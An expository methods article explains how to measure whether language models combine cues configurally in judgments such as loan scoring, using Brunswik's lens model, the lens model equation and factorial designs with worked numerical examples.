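# Measuring configural cue use in language model judgments with lens model methods

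## Cues, judges and the lens model

In configural cue use, the effect of one piece of information on a judgment depends on the other pieces. Psychologists began looking for it in clinicians and stockbrokers in the mid-twentieth century. Whether judges use cues this way is now also a question about large language models, because people ask them for similar judgments, such as which freelancer suits a project or which borrower is a poor risk. Much of the vocabulary for studying configural cue use comes from the lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study perception.

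A lender might give a language model three facts about each applicant (income, repayment history and length of employment) and ask for a score. The model may treat each fact as a separate contribution, so that higher income raises the score and a missed payment lowers it by amounts that don't depend on the other facts. Or it may combine the facts configurally, so that a high income raises the score of an applicant who has always paid on time but barely changes the score of one who has defaulted. The two rules could rank most applicants alike, and a lender couldn't tell from a single score which rule the model used.

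A cue is a piece of information that the judge can see and may use. Here, the cues are the three facts. The criterion is the true state or outcome that the judgment is about, which here is whether the applicant repays. The lender learns this late, and never for the applicants it turns away. The judgment policy is the rule that links the cues to the judgments. A cue weight is the estimated change in the judgment when one cue changes and the other modelled cues stay fixed.

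*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 500 scenarios that separates cue availability (whether a language model can identify a cue when asked directly) from cue influence (how strongly the cue affects the model's judgment). Models could identify cues that did not affect their final judgments to the same degree. For example, a model may correctly report an applicant's missed payment but give it almost no weight in the score.

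### Linear, additive and configural rules

A judgment rule can be linear, additive but nonlinear, or configural, though writers on judgment often contrast only linear and configural rules. In the table below, J is the judgment, the x's are the cues, the b's are fixed numbers, each f is a curve of any shape, and g is a part that no sum of separate curves can reproduce.

| Rule | Form | Loan example |
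|---|---|---|
| Linear | J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ | Each extra thousand of income adds the same number of points. |
| Additive with curved effects | J = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) | Extra income adds many points to a low income and few to a high one, whatever the repayment history. |
| Configural | J = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + g(x₁, x₂) | Extra income adds points only when the repayment history is clean. |

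One can test whether a rule is additive by choosing two incomes and two repayment histories, then calculating how much the rise in income changes the rule's output under each history. If the rule is additive, the change is the same under both histories, even if the rule is nonlinear in each cue. If the changes differ, the rule contains an interaction, which is the statistical name for g.

The confusion between curves and interactions is old. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) described a linear model and a family of "configurational" models. Some of these included products of two cues, to represent a clinician interpreting one cue in light of another. Others only transformed a single cue, because clinicians may take extreme scores more seriously than middling ones. Only the products are configural in the sense used here, because a transformed cue still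 contributes separately from the other cues, and a single curve fully describes its contribution.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate freelancers for projects with a budget of €400 a day. Ratings fell when a freelancer charged either more or less than that. A straight line fitted to this inverted U could be nearly flat, making it look as if price hardly mattered. Giving each price level its own coefficient captures the curve without any interaction term.

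A curved relation between a cue and the judgment can also look like configural judgment. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, distinguished two configural rules, a conjunctive one in which low values dominate the judgment and a disjunctive one in which high values do. A lender who rejects an application over one bad mark is judging conjunctively. Ganzach's test compares cases with the same average but different scatter, such as a patient with two moderate test scores and a patient with one high and one low. If the scattered profile gets the more severe rating, the test points to a disjunctive rule. But a judge who squares each score and adds the results would produce the same pattern. Scores of 5 and 5 give 50, and scores of 9 and 1 give 82, with no interaction between the scores. Ganzach acknowledged this rival explanation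 and preferred the configural one on grounds of parsimony, which is more an argument about theories than a measurement. The check with two values of each cue distinguishes the two explanations, because under the squaring rule raising one score from 1 to 9 adds 80 points whatever the other score is.

### The lens diagram

Brunswik worked mainly on perception, first in Vienna and later at Berkeley. One of the standing problems was size constancy. A person walking away looks about the same size, although their image on the retina shrinks. The perceiver has to infer the true size from cues, none of them wholly reliable. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) treated the validity of cues in the environment and the perceiver's use of them as two separate things to measure. The lens diagram shows them side by side.

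*Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, sets out the modern form of the lens model. The criterion is on the left, the judgment is on the right, and the cues are in a column between them. Lines spread from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgment, like light from an object being focused by a lens. The lines on the left are the ecological validities, which show how strongly each cue is related to the criterion, such as how strongly repayment history is related to actual repayment. The lines on the right are the cue utilizations, which show how strongly each cue is related to the judgment. Other lines join the cues to one another because cues can be related too. For example, people with long employment also tend to earn more. An arc from criterion to judgment represents achievement, the correlation between the two, which the lens model equation later broke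 into parts.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the lens analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Wolf (2003) quotes a 1952 note in which Brunswik credited two of Heider's papers, from 1926 and 1930, with laying the groundwork for it. Brunswik added experiments and quantification, which had held little interest for Heider.

The diagram is useful here because it is symmetrical, so the world can be additive or configural just as the judge can. Suppose a model counts high income in an applicant's favor only when the applicant has a habit of paying. The model may have picked up a real pattern in which income protects lenders only in those cases, or it may have introduced a pattern of its own. Studying only the judge's side can't show which is true. The diagram also has a limit. Kaufmann and colleagues note in a footnote that if the process is not additive, the importance of an individual cue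 may be difficult or impossible to assess. A single number on a cue's line is meaningful only to the extent that the cue works in roughly the same way from case to case.

Brunswik argued that psychologists sampled people carefully but then tested them on a few artificial stimuli. He called for representative design, in which the researcher also samples the cases from the environment to which the results are meant to apply, which preserves the natural correlations among cues. Those correlations make it hard to tell which cue influenced a judgment. In the hiring experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues instead combined every value of each attribute with every value of the others, which isolates each effect, and accepted that the resulting applicants do not resemble the real population.

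### From perception to the clinic

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, was the first to use the lens model outside perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) explain in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that earlier researchers had asked how accurate clinicians were, and that Hammond, in a 1955 paper, also asked how they achieved that accuracy. He proposed to treat the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model".

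Hammond's main example came from his student Todd. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, with scores on an IQ test as the criterion. The clinicians' estimates correlated with the IQ scores at a median of 0.47. Todd then fitted one regression equation to the IQ scores and a separate one to each clinician's estimates, all with the same four cues. The equation for the IQ scores reached a correlation of 0.48, so the typical clinician did about as well as the best linear combination of those cues. Comparing the equations showed that some clinicians used invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. Equations fitted to 39 of the patients predicted the clinicians' estimates for the other 39 at a median correlation of 0.85, so Hammond concluded that a linear, additive model described the clinicians well.

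A second student, Herring, had clinicians predict how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but had no objective outcome to compare the predictions with. Without the left half of the diagram, Herring could only compare the judges' regression equations with one another. This one-sided version became the most common use of the lens model. Researchers call it policy capturing, or judgment analysis. They present many cases, record the judgments and regress them on the cues, one judge at a time.

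Dhami and Mumpower cite Dhami and Ayton's study of British bail decisions as a typical case. Eighty-one judges each decided 41 invented cases described by nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. The researchers included seven duplicates to check whether each judge would decide the same way twice, and held back seven cases to test the fitted policies. Afterwards the judges ranked the cues by importance, so the researchers could compare these rankings with the cue use implied by the decisions. Policy capturing did not have to be linear. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, used analysis of variance to measure configural and nonconfigural use of information separately in two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks.

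A captured policy predicts judgments, but it need not describe the process behind them. Hoffman described this with a term from mineralogy, "paramorphic". Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is correct but incomplete. He also gave an algebraic example. For positive X and Y, the rule √(X² + Y² + 2XY) looks configural because it contains a product of two cues, but it always equals X + Y, so no set of judgments could distinguish the two rules. Claims about configural cue use are therefore claims about the relation between cues and judgments, unless someone has examined the judge's internal process. Hammond expressed a similar caution late in life, writing that he had overemphasised regression, which the lens model does not require.

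### What counts as a language model's judgment

Todd's clinicians wrote down a number, but with a language model the researcher has to decide what counts as the judgment. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the visible answer is usually a random draw from those probabilities.

The nearest equivalent to the clinician's number is a rating that the model writes out. Since a second run can give a different rating, researchers often average several. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, asked for each rating three times on a ten-point scale and analysed the mean. Averaging makes cue weights easier to estimate, but keeping only the average discards the evidence of how much the model's ratings vary between runs.

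A choice is coarser because it doesn't show how close the case was. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five models sort consumer credit applicants into good and bad risks, using a German dataset with 20 cues that include employment and credit history. They fitted one logistic regression to the historical ratings and one to each model's decisions, then compared the weights. The left side of their lens is therefore another judge, as in Herring's study, rather than repayment. On a balanced set of 600 applicants, DeepSeek-v3.2 called only 5.5 percent good risks, so about nine in ten pairs of applicants received identical answers.

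A researcher who can access the token probabilities can avoid the coarseness and the random draw. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI and took as the judgment the log-probability of one answer word minus that of the other. This difference is the log-odds between the two answers, and it varies smoothly even when the answer hardly changes. Models may favour whichever option the prompt names first, so Laubrock averaged over both orders. He excluded conditions from the statistical comparisons if the two words together received less than 30 percent of the probability. For models that normally write out their reasoning first, he supplied an empty, closed reasoning section, so the measurement captures the model's immediate answer, which may differ from the one it would reach after reasoning.

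The choice of output scale can decide whether a policy looks configural. Suppose a clean repayment history adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of approval for every applicant. On the log-odds scale, the rule is additive. In probabilities, the same change raises one applicant from 50 to 73 percent but another only from 95 to 98 percent, so an analyst working with approval rates would report an interaction. Both descriptions are correct, so a report of an interaction means little unless it specifies the scale.

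### Why the form of the policy matters

A short table with one weight or curve per cue can describe an additive policy. Anyone can compare the table with the lender's own rules and use it to predict the model's score for a new applicant. With configural cue use, the table grows quickly. An additive policy with 20 cues needs 20 weights, but a configural one may also need a term for each of the 190 pairs, and more terms if the effect of a cue depends on more than one other.

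This does the most harm when results are averaged, because an audit for discrimination often reports a single average gap between groups. In the hiring experiment, female and Arabic-sounding names changed the average rating by only 0.002 and 0.001 of a point. Hoffmann and colleagues then let every other weight vary by group. When the name was Arabic, the model penalised inexperience less, by 0.071 of a point, and a missing reputation more, by 0.068. These opposite effects had largely cancelled out in the average. Both are small compared with the overall penalty for inexperience, 2.25 points, so the finding is better evidence that an average can hide differences between groups than that the model did much harm in this case.

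The differences were larger in lending. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took real American mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked language models for a recommendation. Their baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones. The gap was 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low scores, so reporting only the gap at average scores would understate the effect of race on the applicants most likely to be refused. Some of the difference between the two gaps could come from the scale, since approval rates near 100 percent leave little room for a gap. But the gap in recommended interest rates, which have no such ceiling, also widened at low scores, from 0.35 to 0.47 percentage points.

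## The lens model equation

A language model's scores may predict loan repayment badly for several reasons. The facts about each applicant (the cues) may carry little information about repayment, the model may give them the wrong weights, or it may not weight them consistently. The lens model equation divides achievement into parts that correspond to these possibilities, plus a part for whatever a weighted sum of the cues leaves out. Any configural cue use falls into that last part, along with several other things.

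Dhami and Mumpower credit the original equation to Hursch, Hammond and Hursch, who published it in 1964. Tucker (1964), in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch*, simplified it to the form researchers have used since.

### The derivation

The starting point is a pair of regressions on the same cases and the same cues. One predicts the criterion, Y_e, and the other predicts the judgments, Y_s (the subscripts stand for the environment and the subject, meaning the judge). Each regression splits its variable into a prediction, Ŷ, and a residual, ε, which is whatever the prediction misses:

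Y_e = Ŷ_e + ε_e

Y_s = Ŷ_s + ε_s

Now rescale Y_e and Y_s so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Rescaling doesn't alter correlations, and the correlation between the two variables now equals their covariance, the average product of their values. Multiplying out the two sums gives four covariances:

r_a = cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(Ŷ_e, ε_s) + cov(ε_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(ε_e, ε_s)

The two middle terms are zero. Least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, and so with any weighted sum of those cues. Both predictions are weighted sums of the same cues, so each is uncorrelated with the other regression's residuals. This step would fail if the two regressions used different cues. Stewart extended the equation to that case in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*.

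A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because Y_e has a variance of one, the standard deviation of its prediction is R_e, and that of its residual is √(1 − R_e²). The same holds for the judge, with R_s. Writing G for the correlation between the two predictions and C for the correlation between the two residuals gives the equation:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

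The equation is an identity. It holds for any judgments and outcomes to which the two regressions are fitted, whether or not the judge or the world is linear. Because it always balances, the balance is no evidence about the judge, and only the sizes of the terms are informative.

### A worked example

Suppose that for one language model and one set of loans, R_e is 0.80, R_s is 0.90, G is 0.70 and C is 0.30. The first term is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.504. The second is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.436, or about 0.078. Achievement is their sum, about 0.58.

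If C were zero, achievement would fall to 0.504. Raising C to 1, its maximum, would increase achievement only to 0.77, because the equation scales C by what the two regressions leave unexplained, which is not much here.

Still, the 0.078 can reverse a practical decision. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked when a judge does worse than a surrogate model, in this case a linear equation fitted to the judge's own judgments. The surrogate applies the judge's weights without deviation, so its correlation with the criterion is G R_e, or 0.56 in the example. With C at 0.30, the language model's correlation is slightly higher, at 0.58, so the part of its judgments that the weighted sum missed makes them more accurate overall. With C at zero, the language model's correlation falls to 0.50, and the lender would do better to use the captured weights instead. The two are equally accurate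 when C is about 0.21.

### Reading the terms for a language model judge

A low r_a means that the model's ranking of applicants has little to do with repayment. r_a can also be negative. Laubrock found that several models' answers tended to order human and AI texts the wrong way round. Because r_a is a correlation, it ignores the general level of the scores, so rating every applicant 20 points too high does not lower it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, add that the equation in effect penalises errors in both directions equally. Lenders seldom weigh the two errors equally, because a default usually costs more than a missed customer.

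R_e depends on the cues and the outcomes, not on the model. If it is low, better weights can't help much, and the lender needs more informative cues. With the same cues, a better language model could improve achievement only by using patterns that the linear regression misses. Dhami and Mumpower describe both R_e and R_s as upper bounds on achievement. That holds when the second term of the equation is zero or negative, but a large positive second term can raise achievement above both.

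R_s is the easiest term to misread, because researchers often call it consistency. A low value means that a weighted sum of the chosen cues reproduces the judgments poorly. A language model that gives the same applicant the same score every time has perfect repeatability, but its R_s can still be low if its rule isn't linear. Hammond and his colleagues separated the two ideas in 1975, using "consistency" for agreement between repeated judgments and "cognitive control" for R_s. Poor repeatability still limits R_s. If two runs over the same applicants correlate at 0.81 and differ only by random error, no rule based on the cues can correlate with either run at more than 0.90, the square root of 0.81.

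A low G means the model weights the cues differently from how they relate to the outcome. For example, it might give more weight to length of employment than to repayment history when repayment history better predicts loan outcomes. Weller and Barkett describe achievement (r_a) as the match between a decision-maker's weights and reality, but in the equation that description fits G better.

G can be high even when a judge's weights are far from the true ones. Take three uncorrelated cues, measured on the same scale, whose true weights are 3, 2 and 1. A judge who weights them equally gets a G of 0.93. A judge who reverses their order, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, still gets 0.71, about the value in the worked example. When cues are correlated, G can be high even if the model relies entirely on the wrong cue. For example, if income and length of employment correlate at 0.9, and repayment depends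 only on length of employment while the model uses only income, G is 0.9.

Karelaia and Hogarth discuss a related critique by Castellan, who argued that mathematical constraints limit what G can mean. Castellan's earlier paper, *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (1973), presented new results on matching. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign that the constraints were a problem across 259 sets of judgment tasks, but they noted that most of those tasks had only two or three cues, often uncorrelated. The constraints are much more likely to be a problem when a language model judges a real applicant from 20 related facts.

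### Where configural cue use appears

Suppose each applicant has either a high or a low income and either a clean or a blemished record, and the four combinations are equally common. A language model always gives 4 points to applicants with both a high income and a clean record, and 0 to everyone else. The best linear fit to these scores predicts 3 points for an applicant with both strengths, 1 for an applicant with one, and −1 for an applicant with neither. Each prediction is off by one point, and R_s is 0.82. Because the model scores identical applicants identically, the entire shortfall from 1 is due to configural cue use.

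The effect of that configural part on C depends on the loans. Suppose the criterion is the profit on each loan, R_e is 0.80, and the two cues have equal linear weights in the profits too, so that G is 1. If everything the linear regression misses in the profits is luck, the model's configural pattern corresponds to nothing in the outcomes, and C is zero. Achievement is then 0.65, while a judge who added the two cues would reach 0.80. But if loans to applicants with both strengths are unusually profitable, in the same pattern as the model's scores and with only a little luck added, C rises to 0.94, and the same policy reaches an achievement of 0.98, well above R_e.

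The table adds three combinations, each with an R_e of 0.80, a G of 1, and the same variance in the judge's residual.

| What the linear model misses in the judgments | What it misses in the profits | R_s | C | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus for having both strengths | Luck | 0.82 | 0 | 0.65 |
| A bonus for having both strengths | The same bonus and a little luck | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| A bonus for having both strengths | The opposite pattern, in which either strength is enough, and a little luck | 0.82 | −0.94 | 0.33 |
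| Random noise | Luck | 0.82 | 0 | 0.65 |
| A third cue, absent from both regressions | The same third cue and a little luck | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The configural judge in an additive world and the merely noisy judge have the same value for every term in the equation. The judge with a well-founded configural rule and the judge who adds up three cues when the analyst has recorded only two also match each other on every term. Collecting more loans wouldn't separate the judges in either pair, because the terms don't contain the information that distinguishes them. Repeating each case can reveal the noise, and adding product terms to the regression can reveal the interactions, but neither step is part of the equation.

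Curved effects cause the same ambiguity. A linear regression would leave most of Gemini's inverted-U response to freelancers' prices in the residual. This would lower R_s even if no cues interacted, and it would raise C if clients' actual satisfaction followed a similar curve.

Goldberg called C the nonlinear component of judgmental accuracy, but that label is too narrow, because an omitted cue can raise C even when every effect is linear. Karelaia and Hogarth list both nonlinearity and omitted cues as explanations, and their data suggest that omitted cues matter. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to infer the cue values themselves and 0.03 where experimenters supplied them. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the comparison is between different studies and Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero where experimental papers hadn't reported it. Omitted cues are still a natural explanation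 for C in language models, since a model given a whole loan file or essay also receives names, phrasing and layout that the analyst may not have coded as cues.

### In-sample fitting and cross-validation

Researchers usually calculate R_e, R_s and G on the same cases they used to estimate the weights. This makes R_e and R_s too high, because least squares fits the weights to chance patterns in the sample as well as to real relations. It tends to make G too low when the true match is good, because estimation errors in each set of weights make the two sets of predictions agree less than the underlying policies do. More exactly, these errors pull G towards C, which is usually smaller, because they arise from the residuals whose correlation is C. Achievement doesn't change, because calculating it doesn't require a regression. The distortions in the other terms offset one another, so the equation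 still holds exactly.

The first application of the equation shows how large the problem can be. Hammond, Hursch and Todd reanalysed clinicians' estimates of 30 patients' IQ scores from ten Rorschach cues. Dhami and Mumpower report that they put the upper limit on achievement at an R_e of 0.79. But with 30 patients, ten cues of pure noise would produce an R² of 10/29 on average, or an R of nearly 0.6. The standard adjustment for the number of cues lowers 0.79 to about 0.65.

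Goldberg had far more data. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists judged how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 patients were from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For the smallest of the seven clinics, with 42 patients, R_e was 0.66, and the judges' averages were 0.84 for R_s and 0.38 for G. For all 861 patients, the values were 0.46, 0.77 and 0.68. All three differences are in the direction expected from overfitting. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the clinics also differed in substance, and one with 181 patients had a G of only 0.24.

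Cross-validation removes the inflation in R_e and R_s. The researcher estimates the weights on some cases, uses them to predict the others, and correlates those predictions with the actual outcomes or judgments. Hammond obtained a cross-validated R_s when he tested his clinicians' equations on 39 new patients. The lens model equation no longer holds exactly on new cases, because the residuals there may correlate slightly with the predictions.

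To calculate G, the researcher applies both sets of weights to the new cases and correlates the resulting predictions. Estimating the two sets on separate cases also keeps shared residuals from biasing G towards C. Neither precaution makes badly estimated weights accurate. In the clinic where Goldberg's judges did best, the surrogates built from all 200 patients were more accurate than the judges in all 29 comparisons. When Goldberg built them from 33 patients and tested them on the other 167, the surrogates were more accurate in only 62 percent of comparisons. Estimating eleven weights well takes more than 33 cases. With a language model, extra judgments are easy to collect, so the limit is usually the number of cases with known outcomes.

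### What the equation needs

A researcher needs only the judgments to test for an interaction. The check with two incomes and two repayment histories does not require knowing whether any applicant repaid. But without a criterion, R_e, G, C and r_a are undefined, and R_s is the only term in the equation that can be computed.

Criteria are often hard to get. An essay may have no definitive correct grade, and a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, who are seldom typical of those who applied. Some researchers substitute expert judgments for the outcome. The calculation is the same, but r_a then measures agreement with the experts, and a high C may mean only that the language model and the experts combine cues in the same configural way or respond to the same uncoded cue.

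Linear regression also fits poorly when the criterion is a yes or a no, such as repaid or defaulted. Hamm and Yang (2017), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, compared four methods on the same judgments about patients. Logistic regression accounted for a larger share of achievement than linear regression did, but it was more vulnerable to correlated cues when there were few cases. For up to a quarter of the participants, the most important cue differed between methods. The choice of method also affects C. If repayment and the model's approvals both follow additive rules on the log-odds scale, linear regressions can leave similar curves in both sets of residuals, which raises C even though neither rule contains an interaction on that scale. Hamm and Yang also tried adjusting the yes-or-no judgments by the judges' stated confidence, which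 raised achievement slightly. For a language model, the log-odds that Laubrock used provide a similarly graded judgment without an extra question.

Estimating G and C requires a criterion, so a researcher needs real cases with known outcomes, such as whether applicants repaid their loans or defaulted. Invented cases, like those in the hiring experiment, are well suited to testing for interactions but have no such outcomes. Testing both whether a language model uses cues configurally and whether doing so makes it more accurate will therefore often require two sets of cases.

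## How to split a model's judgments into weights, interactions and noise

A configural judge and a noisy one can have identical terms in the lens model equation. A researcher can tell them apart by setting the cue values and presenting each case more than once. The usual method is a factorial design, in which the researcher writes a case for every combination of the chosen cue values and uses analysis of variance to divide the variation in the judgments among the separate cues, their interactions and noise.

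Factorial designs come from agricultural research. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates. Fisher argued that experimenters seldom know in advance that one factor acts independently of the others, so they should vary the factors together.

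Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer introduced the method to judgment research in 1968 with a study of radiologists, in which interactions had little overall influence. Slovic applied it to two stockbrokers the same year. He wrote that earlier regression methods had described cue weights well but failed to describe configural judgment, although experts generally claimed to judge configurally.

### Writing the cases

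The first step is to choose a short list of cues. Slovic asked one of the brokers for the smallest number of facts on which he could comfortably base a recommendation, and the broker named 11, such as a stock's yield and its recent sales volume. The broker agreed that each fact could take just two values, such as high or low, and that no combination would make a company too strange to judge. Loan cues need the same check for strange combinations. A 22-year-old applicant can't have 20 years of employment, so a model's score for such an applicant is weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

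Two values per cue are enough to detect an interaction, but detecting a curve, such as Gemini's inverted-U response to price, takes at least three. The distance between the values also affects the size of the measured effect. A researcher who compares incomes of €20,000 and €200,000 will find a larger income effect than one who compares €30,000 and €40,000, even if the model's policy is the same.

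The cases should then differ only in the cues. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between two similar products, one of which carried some combination of claims that it was popular, that experts recommended it, and that few were left. A neutral sentence replaced each absent claim, so every combination had the same number of sentences and an effect of length could not be mistaken for an interaction. Likewise, if one version of a loan file has a sentence about missed payments, the other should have a sentence of similar length about payments made on time.

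Position also needs to be balanced, because a model may favor whatever comes first. GPT-4o picked the first-listed product in 56.3 percent of trials across Buecheler and colleagues' main tests, and they had put the product with the claims first in exactly half of those trials. Three facts about an applicant can appear in six orders. If income always comes first, any advantage of first place will look like a larger weight on income.

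The researcher should also phrase the request in several ways and use each phrasing equally often with every case. If each case has its own phrasing, the researcher cannot separate the effect of the phrasing from the effect of the cues. Assigning phrasings at random also works when there are many calls, although differences between phrasings then add to the noise. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick the better of two candidate answers, and combined every phrasing with both orders of the answers. This let them estimate separately how much the verdicts varied with phrasing, with order, with the combination of the two, and from call to call.

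Each call should start a new conversation, so that one applicant can't influence the score of the next. Slovic couldn't prevent this with the brokers, who took home a notebook of invented companies and worked through it over three weeks. The researcher should also count refusals and unreadable answers for each case. Buecheler and colleagues dropped one model because it gave no usable answer in 21 percent of trials. If a model mostly refuses to score applicants with bad repayment histories, discarding those calls leaves the cues correlated and undoes the main benefit of the design.

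Presenting every combination takes more cases than changing one cue at a time, but the shorter method can't detect interactions at all.

### An invented loan judge

The judge in this example is invented, so we can check every calculation against its true rule. It scores loan applicants on three cues, each coded +1 when favourable (high income, good repayment history, long employment) and −1 when unfavourable.

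score = 50 + 10 × income + 15 × history + 5 × employment + 5 × income × history + noise

The noise changes from run to run, averages zero and has a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 points. Without the noise, the eight possible applicants receive these scores:

| Income | History | Long employment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 85 | 75 |
| High | Bad | 45 | 35 |
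| Low | Good | 55 | 45 |
| Low | Bad | 35 | 25 |

Changing one cue at a time would miss part of this rule. The weakest applicant gets 25 points. High income alone adds 10, a good history alone adds 20, and long employment alone adds 10. Adding these to the 25 predicts 65 points for an applicant with all three strengths, but the judge gives 85.

Each coefficient is the average, across all eight cases, of the score multiplied by its code. For income this gives (85 + 75 + 45 + 35 − 55 − 45 − 35 − 25) / 8, or 10. The code for the interaction is the product of the income and history codes, so it is +1 when the two codes match and −1 when they differ. The interaction coefficient is therefore (85 + 75 + 35 + 25 − 45 − 35 − 55 − 45) / 8, or 5. Because the eight cases include every combination equally often, the codes are uncorrelated and each average isolates one term. A least-squares regression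 gives the same coefficients.

Each code has a variance of one across the eight cases, so each term contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance of the judgments.

| Part of the judgment | Variance | Share of the variance of single calls |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10² = 100 | 25% |
| History | 15² = 225 | 56.25% |
| Employment | 5² = 25 | 6.25% |
| All additive effects | 350 | 87.5% |
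| Income × history | 5² = 25 | 6.25% |
| Noise | 25 | 6.25% |
| Total | 400 | 100% |

A linear regression on single calls would have an R_s of about 0.94, the square root of 0.875. The lens model equation leaves the other 12.5 percent of the variance in one residual. The factorial design shows that half of that residual is configural cue use and half is noise.

The coding affects how the coefficients read. Many regression programs code two-valued cues as 0 and 1, and with that coding the same judge becomes

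score = 25 + 10 × income + 20 × history + 10 × employment + 20 × income × history

The two equations give the same score for any given applicant, but the interaction coefficient is half the income coefficient in the original equation and twice it in this one. Although the income coefficient happens to be 10 in both, its meaning depends on the coding. With −1 and +1, it is half the average effect of income. With 0 and 1, it is the whole effect of income for applicants with a bad history. A published coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the coding.

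### Variance shares and conditional effects

The interaction accounts for only 6.7 percent of the variance that remains after noise is removed (25 of 375 units), yet high income adds 30 points when the repayment history is good and only 10 when it is bad. A lender who relied on the average effect of 20 points would misjudge the effect of high income by 10 points for every applicant.

The interaction's share of the variance looks small because variance depends on the squares of the coefficients. The history coefficient is three times the interaction coefficient, so it contributes nine times the variance. Effects are added without squaring, following Yates's rule, which Walwyn and colleagues give: the effect of one factor at a given level of another is its average effect plus or minus the interaction. Effects measured between the two levels of a cue are twice the coefficients, so the average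 income effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. The effect of income is therefore 30 at one level of the other cue and 10 at the other level.

Variance shares also depend on the mix of cases. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this decomposition, functional ANOVA, which works for cues with any number of values. It splits a rule into a constant, one curve per cue, one surface per pair of cues, and so on. When the cues are independent, each part must average zero over each of its cues, so a pair's surface can't contain anything that a single cue's curve could express. These averages run over a distribution of cases, so changing the distribution changes the parts. If 90 percent of applicants have a good history, and the other cues are still evenly split and independent, the interaction's share of the noise-free variance falls from 6.7 to 2.9 percent and the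 average effect of income rises from 20 to 28 points. The judge's rule is the same, with conditional effects of income still at 30 and 10 points.

Slovic made a similar case for effect sizes. For Broker A, who had helped choose the cues, interactions explained 7 percent of the variance in the ratings, and the separate cues explained 72 percent. When Slovic instead added up how far each statistically significant effect moved the average rating, interactions made up 27 percent of the total. The interaction between the trend in a stock's recent high prices and the trend in its recent lows explained only 1.7 percent of the variance, but its effect was 0.48 points, compared with an average effect of 0.23 points for the trend in the highs. By Yates's rule, rising highs changed the rating by 0.71 points in one direction for stocks with one trend in their lows, and by 0.25 points in the opposite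 direction for the rest. If those estimates are right, the average effect of the highs has the wrong sign for half the companies.

Slovic's summed index includes only the effects that passed a significance test, so the small effects in it tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated. Conditional effects avoid this problem if the researcher reports them for every pair of cues, whether or not the interaction is significant. Each conditional effect uses only half the data, so its standard error is √2 times that of an average effect. With four runs per case, the standard error is 1.8 points for the loan judge's average income effect and 2.5 for each conditional effect, which is still small enough to distinguish an effect of 30 points from one of 10.

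Researchers who are sure that two treatments don't interact can take the average effect of each as its effect when given alone. Walwyn and colleagues describe a tradition of clinical trials that do this, crossing two treatments only to answer two questions with one group of patients. One such trial gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither. If the treatments do interact, the average effect of each differs from its effect alone. For the loan judge, using the average would give an income effect of 20 points for applicants with a bad history, double the true figure.

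### Telling noise from interactions

With one run per case, the researcher has eight scores and eight quantities to estimate: the average, three separate cue effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. No data remain for estimating the noise, and every coefficient mixes a real effect with chance.

Slovic faced this problem with the brokers, who rated each company once. He treated most interactions among three or more facts as zero and used their apparent size to measure error. Under that assumption, a broker who really did combine three facts would seem noisier, which would make the pairwise interactions harder to detect. With a language model, the researcher can send the same text again. The cues are identical each time, so differences between the scores can't come from the cues, however complicated the rule is.

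Suppose the researcher runs each of the eight loan cases k times. The variance of each case's scores, computed with k − 1 as the divisor and averaged over the eight cases, estimates the noise variance of 25. Each coefficient is an average of 8k scores with plus or minus signs, so noise gives it a variance of 25/(8k). On average, the square of an estimated coefficient exceeds the true square by this amount, which is 3.1 with one run per case and 0.78 with four.

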